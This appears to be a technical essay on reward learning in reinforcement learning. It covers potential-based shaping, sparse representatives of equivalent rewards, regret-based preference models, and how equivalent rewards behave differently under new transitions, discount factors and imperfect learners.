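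Of the experts' rewards, 68% were overfitted to the chosen algorithm or its settings, and 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under them differed from what the expert wanted. A method that perfectly recovered the designer's reward would therefore have recovered the wrong aim about half the time, even in a task with only four numbers to choose. Interviews suggested that this happened because experts tended to treat the reward as a rating of how good each action is in each state, while a learning algorithm adds the rewards up. Such ratings are closer to an advantage function than to a goal reward.

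Later evidence suggests that choosing weights is hard even for people who already have the right features. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the eight features of a moon-landing game and asked them to set the weights to match an expert's preferences. Five saw only the returns that their weights assigned to example runs. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert, and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. The groups are small, but the result is a reason not to infer much from the exact size of any entry that a designer wrote.

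### Density as an aid and as part of the aim

Robot benchmarks often provide two rewards for the same task, one that specifies the goal and one that helps the robot learn to reach it. *RDA* (2026) describes two benchmark collections that each have a binary success signal and a dense reward that the developers wrote by hand. One collection's dense reward combines distance terms with success bonuses, and the other's includes parts such as balance penalties and closeness to the goal. *R^2E* (2026) compares a success signal with dense rewards that researchers wrote for two other collections and with dense rewards that a language model generated. Neither paper reports how common each kind of reward is, but in these benchmarks the reward meant for training is dense, whether a person or a model wrote it, and the sparse one serves mainly as a baseline.

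The sparsity assumption is false here if the designer's reward is the dense reward that trained the agent. If the designer's reward is the success signal, the assumption is true, but a search can find that signal only if the hints have the potential form. Otherwise the dense reward and the success signal belong to different equivalence classes, and no choice of potential can turn one into the other.

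Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this problem in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, and a potential learned from a model's comparisons of images provides feedback along the way. They set the potential to zero at the end of an episode and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere, so the shaped reward for reaching the goal always stays above 0.1. The dense feedback is there only to help the agent learn, and a search of the equivalence class can still find the original goal reward.

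Training speed is another way to check whether a dense reward was only a training aid. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent turns a crystal to a target orientation. A dense reward that also depended on the direction and size of each turn sped up training, but agents trained without it eventually performed just as well. The paper calls the simpler reward sparse even though it gives −1 at every step, with +100 at the target. Practitioners often use "sparse" for rewards that give little information about which action is better, so we can't infer from the term how many entries are zero.

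A dense reward can still be hard to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared two rewards that each gave every state its own value, and agents learned much more slowly from the one that hardly separated good actions from bad ones.

### Judging what happens or how well the agent chose

People can also communicate an aim by comparing two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. To infer a reward from such comparisons, one needs a model of how people make them. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each segment, which gives its partial return, and probably prefer the larger sum:

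$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\sum_{\sigma_2} r - \sum_{\sigma_1} r\big)}.$$

Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed that people respond instead to regret, the return lost through the decisions in the segment. Regret is minus the sum of the optimal advantages, so the formula is the same with $A^*$ in place of $r$.

The two models make different predictions in the undiscounted corridor with −1 per move. Walking from room 3 to room 1, next to the goal, takes two moves, and so does walking from room 2 to room 4, at the far wall. Both walks therefore have a partial return of −2, and the usual model predicts an even split. The walk towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the walk towards the goal.

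If people judged segments by partial return, their judgments could be used to distinguish the members of a shaping class. At $\gamma = 1$, shaping changes a segment's partial return by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. A judge using the advantage reward would get totals of 0 and −4 for the two walks, while a judge using the designer's reward would get −2 for both. We could then infer from a judge's choices which reward she had in mind, without a sparsity rule. Regret is the same for every member, so judgments based on it leave the class as ambiguous as behaviour does.

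Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited online. The subjects learned the delivery task with dollar amounts in place of rewards, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. In pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. When there were few preferences to learn from, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model.

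This is good evidence against pure partial return, especially since Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data to favor that model. The evidence that people compute regret is weaker. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for people's actual answers, compared with 54% for partial return. Some subjects answered "same", which keeps any model's loss well above zero. The data also come from a single task without randomness, and the subjects had learned its reward beforehand.

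The regret model applies only if people can recognise a good decision, which they may be unable to do in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores steering people towards a chosen model. It notes that partial return remains attractive because it simplifies reward learning and much research builds on it.

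### When a learned advantage serves as the reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but a researcher assumes they judge by partial return. The researcher looks for a function $g$ whose sums over segments explain the choices. Those choices depend on sums of $A^*$, so the best fit is $g = A^*$. In 2023, Knox and colleagues concluded that methods of this kind learn an approximate advantage function, which the researcher then mistakes for a reward. The researcher would end up with the advantage reward without anyone knowing the optimal value or looking for sparsity.

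The mix-up is harmless if the fit is exact, because the advantage reward has the same optimal policies as the original. But comparisons between segments of equal length don't fully determine $g$, because adding a constant to every entry changes both segments' sums by the same amount and leaves the fit just as good.

In the corridor, the exact advantages are 0 for a step towards the goal, −2 for a step away and −1 for hitting the wall. Adding 1.2 to each gives 1.2, −0.8 and 0.2. The best action in each room still has the highest number, but an agent that adds up rewards can now walk back and forth between two rooms and gain 0.4 per round trip, without limit. It has no reason to enter the goal, which would stop these gains. Potential shaping can't repair this, because at $\gamma = 1$ it leaves the sum around a loop unchanged. A search for the sparsest member would therefore cover a class that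 doesn't contain the intended reward.

The same thing can happen when $g$ is too high in only some states, if those states form a loop with a positive sum. If all loops have negative sums, the agent is instead biased towards ending the episode, which is harmful in tasks that should continue, such as keeping a robot upright.

Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with artificial preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest value in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, about 7%. The sign of the best loop predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those runs, and both agents were close to optimal in the other two. The mistake therefore usually did no harm, which may help explain why methods that assume partial return work so well in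 practice.

One remedy is to subtract the highest value in each state, so that every state's maximum is zero. After this change, the two agents performed identically on all 90 grids. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because the subtraction could change which policy is best if people had actually judged by partial return.

They prefer to let segments continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each step after it. In the corridor, one segment might then be a step into the goal followed by a step of waiting there, and another might be two steps towards the goal. Neither contains a mistake, so people should like them equally. The inflated function gives the first 1.2 and the second 2.4, so it no longer fits that preference. On 30 grids, adding such segments moved the maxima much closer to zero, though not all the way.

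*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes contrastive preference learning, which avoids the intermediate reward by learning a policy directly from people's comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual fine-tuning of language models doesn't need the partial-return assumption either. Because it treats each response as a separate one-step problem, only the ranking of responses to the same prompt matters, and the same program works whether its scores are rewards or advantages.

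### Tasks that fit the assumption

A sparse reward describes the aim best in tasks with a clear test of success and no penalty for the steps along the way, such as opening a drawer or reaching a marked square. It also fits tasks with one disaster to avoid and many safe actions, like the balancing robot. People's judgments of single decisions are also sparse when most of the available actions are fine and only a few deserve criticism.

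Driving and deliveries don't fit the assumption of sparsity, because time, fuel and comfort matter at every step. For some of these tasks, a search for the sparsest reward would reveal the mismatch. Take a 10 × 10 grid of plain road with the destination in one corner, a reward of −1 for each of its 396 possible moves, and no discounting. There are 178 pairs of neighbouring cells outside the destination, and 38 moves that run into the edge. By the same loop argument as in the corridor, each pair and each edge move must contribute at least one non-zero entry, so every member of the class has at least 216. Anyone who sees that count will know that the assumption was wrong. With discounting, shaping can turn the same rewards into a single kind of reward for arriving, as it almost did at the intersection, and the number of non-zero entries then doesn't reveal the error.

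## What depends on which representative is used

If every member of a shaping class has the same optimal policies, a designer who only wants a good policy could use any of them and may not need to find the intended reward. Jenner and Gleave note that the equivalence holds for any transition probabilities and starting states, so the members should stay interchangeable even when someone moves the reward to a new environment.

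The theorem applies only when every transition the agent can make carries its proper shaping term, the agent discounts by the same factor that appears in that term, and the agent finds an optimal policy. Otherwise, two equivalent rewards can lead to different behaviour.

### A shortcut that the reward doesn't cover

In the fork, the agent reaches the goal from S through $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, or gives up by choosing B. Suppose someone opens a shortcut from S directly to $a_3$. The old reward has no entry for this move, and a programmer fills the gap with zero. The five equally sparse rewards now give these returns at $\gamma = 0.9$:

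| Only non-zero entry | Long way | Shortcut | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_3$ → goal: 1 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0 | Shortcut |
| $a_2$ → $a_3$: 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | Long way |
| $a_1$ → $a_2$: 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | Long way |
| Choosing A: 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | Long way |
| Choosing B: −0.729 | 0 | 0 | −0.729 | Either route |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because zero is the wrong entry in four of the rows. If the designer attached no reward to the shortcut itself, its shaped reward should be $0.9\,\Phi(a_3) - \Phi(S)$. This equals 0.9 for the reward on choosing A and $0.9 - 0.729 = 0.171$ for the penalty on B. With the correct entries, the shortcut is better by 0.171 under all five rewards. But to calculate these entries, the programmer needs the potential that separates the stored reward from the designer's, so they must already know the designer's reward.

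The penalty on B is the advantage reward, where zero means that a move is as good as the best known one. Giving new moves a default reward of zero therefore makes them all look optimal, however bad they are. If someone adds a trapdoor at S that ends the episode with no reward, the long way still scores 0.729 higher than the trapdoor under the other four rewards, but the two tie under the advantage reward.

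Zero can also be the wrong default for the reward the designer wrote. In the four-room corridor with a penalty of 1 per move, a new passage from room 4 to room 1 would carry no penalty if its entry were left at zero, although the designer would presumably have given it one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the sparsest member of that class gives a reward of 9 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Zero is the right entry for the passage in this sparse representative, because shaping cancels the passage's penalty like any other, so the sparse representative extends to the new move better than the designer's own table does.

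Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data from a noisy expert do not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions, and that shaping leaves further freedom. If a new environment makes very different states reachable, the agent's behavior there depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its built-in preference among rewards that fit the data equally well. Preferring sparse rewards and setting unconstrained rewards to zero are both such biases.

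### Planning without settling on one reward

One can also choose a policy without deciding which reward is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and plan with it as if it were the true one, without estimating how much return this could lose. They instead compute, for each candidate reward, how much less return a policy would earn than the best policy for that reward, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

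Across the five rewards in the table, the long way loses at most 0.171, when the reward belongs on arrival, and the shortcut loses at most 0.729. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ has a worst-case loss equal to the larger of $0.171(1-q)$ and $0.729q$. This loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $q = 0.19$, where it is about 0.139. The cautious agent therefore takes the long way 81% of the time.

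Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they don't assume any probabilities over rewards. The shortcut gains 0.171 if the reward belongs on arrival and loses 0.729 if it belongs on any of the three earlier steps, while the penalty on B makes no difference. With probabilities, the shortcut is therefore worth taking only if the reward on arrival is more than 4.26 times as probable as the three others together. All the candidates tie on the count, and the reward on choosing A does best on the total, so neither measure justifies the shortcut, even though the designer of the fork would want the agent to take it.

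The worst-case approach gives little protection if the shortcut's entry is also uncertain. If that entry could be anything from −1 to 1, the best mixture of the two routes could still lose about 0.70, almost the full value of the task. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution and require more feedback. In the fork, asking the designer whether the agent may skip $a_1$ and $a_2$ would help.

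### A different discount factor

Suppose an agent can either collect a reward of 1 on its first step, which ends the episode, or follow a path that gives a reward of 2 on the fourth step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the path is worth $2 \times 0.9^3 = 1.458$, so the agent should take it. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the path is worth 0.686, so the immediate reward is better. The better option changes at $\gamma \approx 0.794$.

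The advantage reward computed at $\gamma = 0.9$ is −0.458 for taking the immediate reward and zero for every step on the path. An agent that optimizes these same values will follow the path at every discount factor, including $\gamma = 0.7$.

The telescoping sum shows what went wrong. If the shaping terms contain $\gamma_0$ but the agent discounts by $\gamma_1$, the potentials no longer cancel. Along a run they add up to

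$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_0 - \gamma_1)\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma_1\Phi(s_2) + \gamma_1^2\Phi(s_3) + \cdots\big].$$

The second part acts as a real reward for entering states with a high potential. The three states along the path have optimal values 1.62, 1.8 and 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.7$ the extra reward is therefore

$$0.2 \times (1.62 + 0.7 \times 1.8 + 0.49 \times 2) = 0.772,$$

which raises the path's return from 0.686 back to 1.458.

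Choosing the sparsest member doesn't solve this problem. As in the fork, the class contains every reward that preserves the difference between the two runs. One of these has a single non-zero entry of −0.458 for the immediate choice, and others have a single non-zero entry of 0.458, 0.509, 0.565 or 0.628 on one of the path's four steps. All of them are sparser than the designer's reward, which has two non-zero entries, and all favour the path at any positive discount factor. Minimising the total gives −0.458 for the immediate choice, 0.458 for the first step of the path, or a mixture of the two. None of these results contains the separate sizes of the designer's two non-zero entries, which the agent would need to choose correctly at a new discount factor.

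*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a method can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping at one discount factor, its data never guarantee the right optimal policies at another. The only exception is an environment where, in every state, all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the discount factor never affects a decision. Two rewards that fit the data can be as far apart at the new discount factor as the paper's distance measure allows, however small the change in discount factor. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor for the expert has the same problem.

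When potentials are very large, a tiny change in $\gamma$ can change the agent's choice. A potential of −1,000 on the first state of the path changes the reward for entering it by −900 and the reward for leaving it by +1,000. Once discounted, these changes cancel at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.89$ they add up to $-900 + 890 = -10$, so the agent takes the immediate reward, even though the path is still worth about 1.41 to the designer.

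A rule that selects small rewards would avoid this extreme case. The potential connecting two members is the difference between their optimal values, $\Phi = V^* - V^{*\prime}$, and if every entry of a reward is at most $m$ in size, its optimal values are at most $m/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Keeping the entries small therefore limits how badly a change of discount can distort the reward, but the change can still reverse a decision, as in the choice between 1 now and 2 later.

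Whether the agent should change its choice depends on why the discount factor changed. If the designer lowered it only to make training easier, they may still want the agent to follow the path, and the advantage reward would preserve that preference. Knox and colleagues point out a related benefit when the function is learned from people's comparisons of single steps. Such comparisons don't determine a discount factor, but if the learned function is exactly the advantage, any discount factor will give the right policies. If the discount factor is instead 0.7 because the agent now has a 30% chance of being interrupted after each step, the designer would want the agent to take the immediate reward.

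### The same moves with different probabilities

A change in dynamics can cause trouble even without creating new transitions. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal across a river. The bridge takes one step and succeeds 98% of the time. Otherwise the agent falls in and the episode ends with no reward. The road takes two steps and always succeeds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bridge is worth 0.98 and the road 0.9. A storm then reduces the bridge's success rate to 50%.

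| Reward | Bridge, good weather | Road, good weather | Bridge, storm | Road, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Advantage reward stored by transition | 0 | −0.08 | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| Advantage stored by state and action | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

The second and third rows come from the same potential, the optimal value in good weather. If the reward is stored by transition, it is 0.02 for crossing the bridge and −0.98 for falling in. These average to zero in good weather and −0.48 in a storm, so the agent switches to the road when there is a storm. If the reward is stored by state and action, choosing the bridge always gives the zero calculated in good weather, so the agent still uses the bridge in a storm.

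Fu and colleagues give the algebra for deterministic worlds. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, a shaped reward stored by state and action has the form

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

A reward stored as one number per state and action depends on the old transition function $T$. When the transitions change, the middle term is still computed from the old next state, so the reward is generally no longer in the designer's shaping class. The logarithm of an expert's policy has the same problem because it also has one entry per state and action.

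Their 2017 experiments illustrate this. They learned two rewards in random 16-state worlds, one that could depend on the action and one that depended only on the state, and then tested both under new transition probabilities. The reward that could depend on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than choosing at random, while the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour. The true reward was also state-only, which favoured the state-only method. In a harder test, they taught a simulated four-legged robot to run and then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130. Training on the true reward scored 316, and reusing a policy that had imitated the original gait scored −59.

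Storing rewards by transition requires knowing the reward for each possible outcome, but behaviour reveals only the average. In the coin game from earlier, the agent could pass for 0.3 or flip a fair coin that paid 1 for heads. Paying 1 for tails instead would be just as sparse and lead to the same behaviour with the fair coin, even though the two rewards aren't in the same shaping class. If the coin is later replaced with one that lands heads 90% of the time, the agent should keep flipping under the first reward and pass under the second.

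Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, one can redistribute reward among the next states so that the old averages stay the same and the new averages take any values. For a coin that goes from 50% to 49% heads, paying 100 for heads and charging 99 for tails keeps the old average of 0.5 and gives a new one of −1.49. A preference for small rewards would rule out this example too. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action avoids this ambiguity but has the problem with the storm.

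### Learners that don't find the optimum

Equivalent rewards can also lead to different behaviour in an unchanged environment if the agent has limited time to learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this for Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action and corrects it after every step. A learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with all estimates at zero is equivalent to one that receives no shaping and starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$.

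1. After a step with reward $r$, the first learner's correction is proportional to $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$.
2. The second learner's estimates are higher by the potential of each state, so its correction contains the same terms and is equal to the first learner's.
3. The gap between their estimates therefore never changes. It is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners make the same choices if they go only by the differences between estimates.

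Training on a different representative therefore amounts to starting from a different guess about the values of states. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic worlds, optimistic starting values keep this growth polynomial.

Even the advantage reward, which penalizes mistakes immediately, can be hard to learn from. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with it on a 25 × 25 grid. When the value estimates all started at 1, or all at −1, the agents didn't reach a good policy within 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at zero, the agents improved quickly but took much longer to settle, which starting values of size 0.01 fixed. If every estimate starts too high,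 the agent has to try all the actions before it can tell which is best, and if every estimate starts too low, the first action it tries can look best simply because its estimate has risen.

The paper's remedy is to add a constant to all non-terminal potentials, which can compensate for badly chosen starting values. In a task with a goal reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ and starting values of 1, the recommended constant is −1. Every ordinary step then earns 0.1 more, and every step that ends the episode earns 1 more, whether it reaches the goal or lava. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the lava can attract the agent early in training.

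Agents that plan only a few steps ahead also respond differently to equivalent rewards. In the original fork, an agent that adds up its next three rewards can't tell A from B if the only reward is for reaching the goal. If the reward is on choosing A or the penalty is on choosing B, it can tell them apart by looking one step ahead. So the most useful representative for a short-sighted agent may be one that would mislead it about a shortcut.

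A fixed representative is also useful in robust training. There, an agent trains against an adversary that may alter the reward within a set limit, so that the agent learns to do well even if the original reward was slightly wrong. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the adversary can make useless changes by moving within a shaping class. If two actions lead to the same next state and earn $r_1$ and $r_2$, the choice between them depends only on the difference $r_1 - r_2$, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it.

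They replace each class with a single representative and prove that this doesn't change the worst-case value of any policy, once they fix the potential of the starting state at zero. In their small grid experiment, an ordinary adversary kept spending a substantial part of its updates on changes that shaping could undo. Removing those changes led to a better worst-case return. Their method for larger tasks selects the representative that is smallest under the same measure that limits the adversary, and learns the potential with a neural network. (The measure isn't the count or the total, so this isn't a search for sparsity.)

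To test whether the choice within a class mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with altered rewards and then gradually added the removed shaping back. The training budget stayed the same:

| Share of removed shaping added back | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|
| None | −188 ± 9 |
| 25% | −197 ± 15 |
| 50% | −207 ± 12 |
| 75% | −252 ± 19 |
| All (the original reward) | −260 ± 16 |

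These five rewards are interchangeable in theory, so the decline comes from how the agent learned. The differences are small in practice, since the same method reached about 3,386 on this task without the alterations. Having a systematic rule for choosing a representative mattered more than which rule it was. Least squares gave −199 ± 9, which overlaps with the result for the paper's own rule, while a random potential gave −226 ± 37.

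### Reading one reward and training on another

People inspect a reward partly to predict what an agent will do in new situations. A sparse representative makes this easy, but the prediction can be wrong if the agent uses a different member of the class. Suppose the stored reward for the fork is 0.729 for choosing A, but an inspector sees the equivalent reward of 1 for reaching the goal. She would expect the agent to use the shortcut when it opens. But if the program fills the missing entry with zero, the agent will take the long way.

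Jenner and Gleave raise a similar concern about training. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so the policy an agent learns from the original reward may differ from the one a reader would expect from the simplified version. They expect this to matter most in tasks where finding a good policy is difficult. For example, an agent may never find the goal even though the sparse equivalent of its training reward looks sensible.

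The place and size of a single entry can also mislead the reader. A penalty of −0.729 on B measures only what the agent gives up by not choosing A, but a safety inspector might think something bad happens at B and ask for it to be locked. Doubling the reward at the goal would double the penalty without any change to B.

To predict the agent's behaviour, an inspector should look at the reward the agent actually uses, including the values the program assigns to missing entries. Sparse equivalents are more useful for questioning the designer. An inspector could show her several, along with what each would make the agent do if someone opened a shortcut, added a trapdoor or changed the discount factor. She may find it easier to say which of these behaviours she wants than to recognise her aim in a table of numbers.
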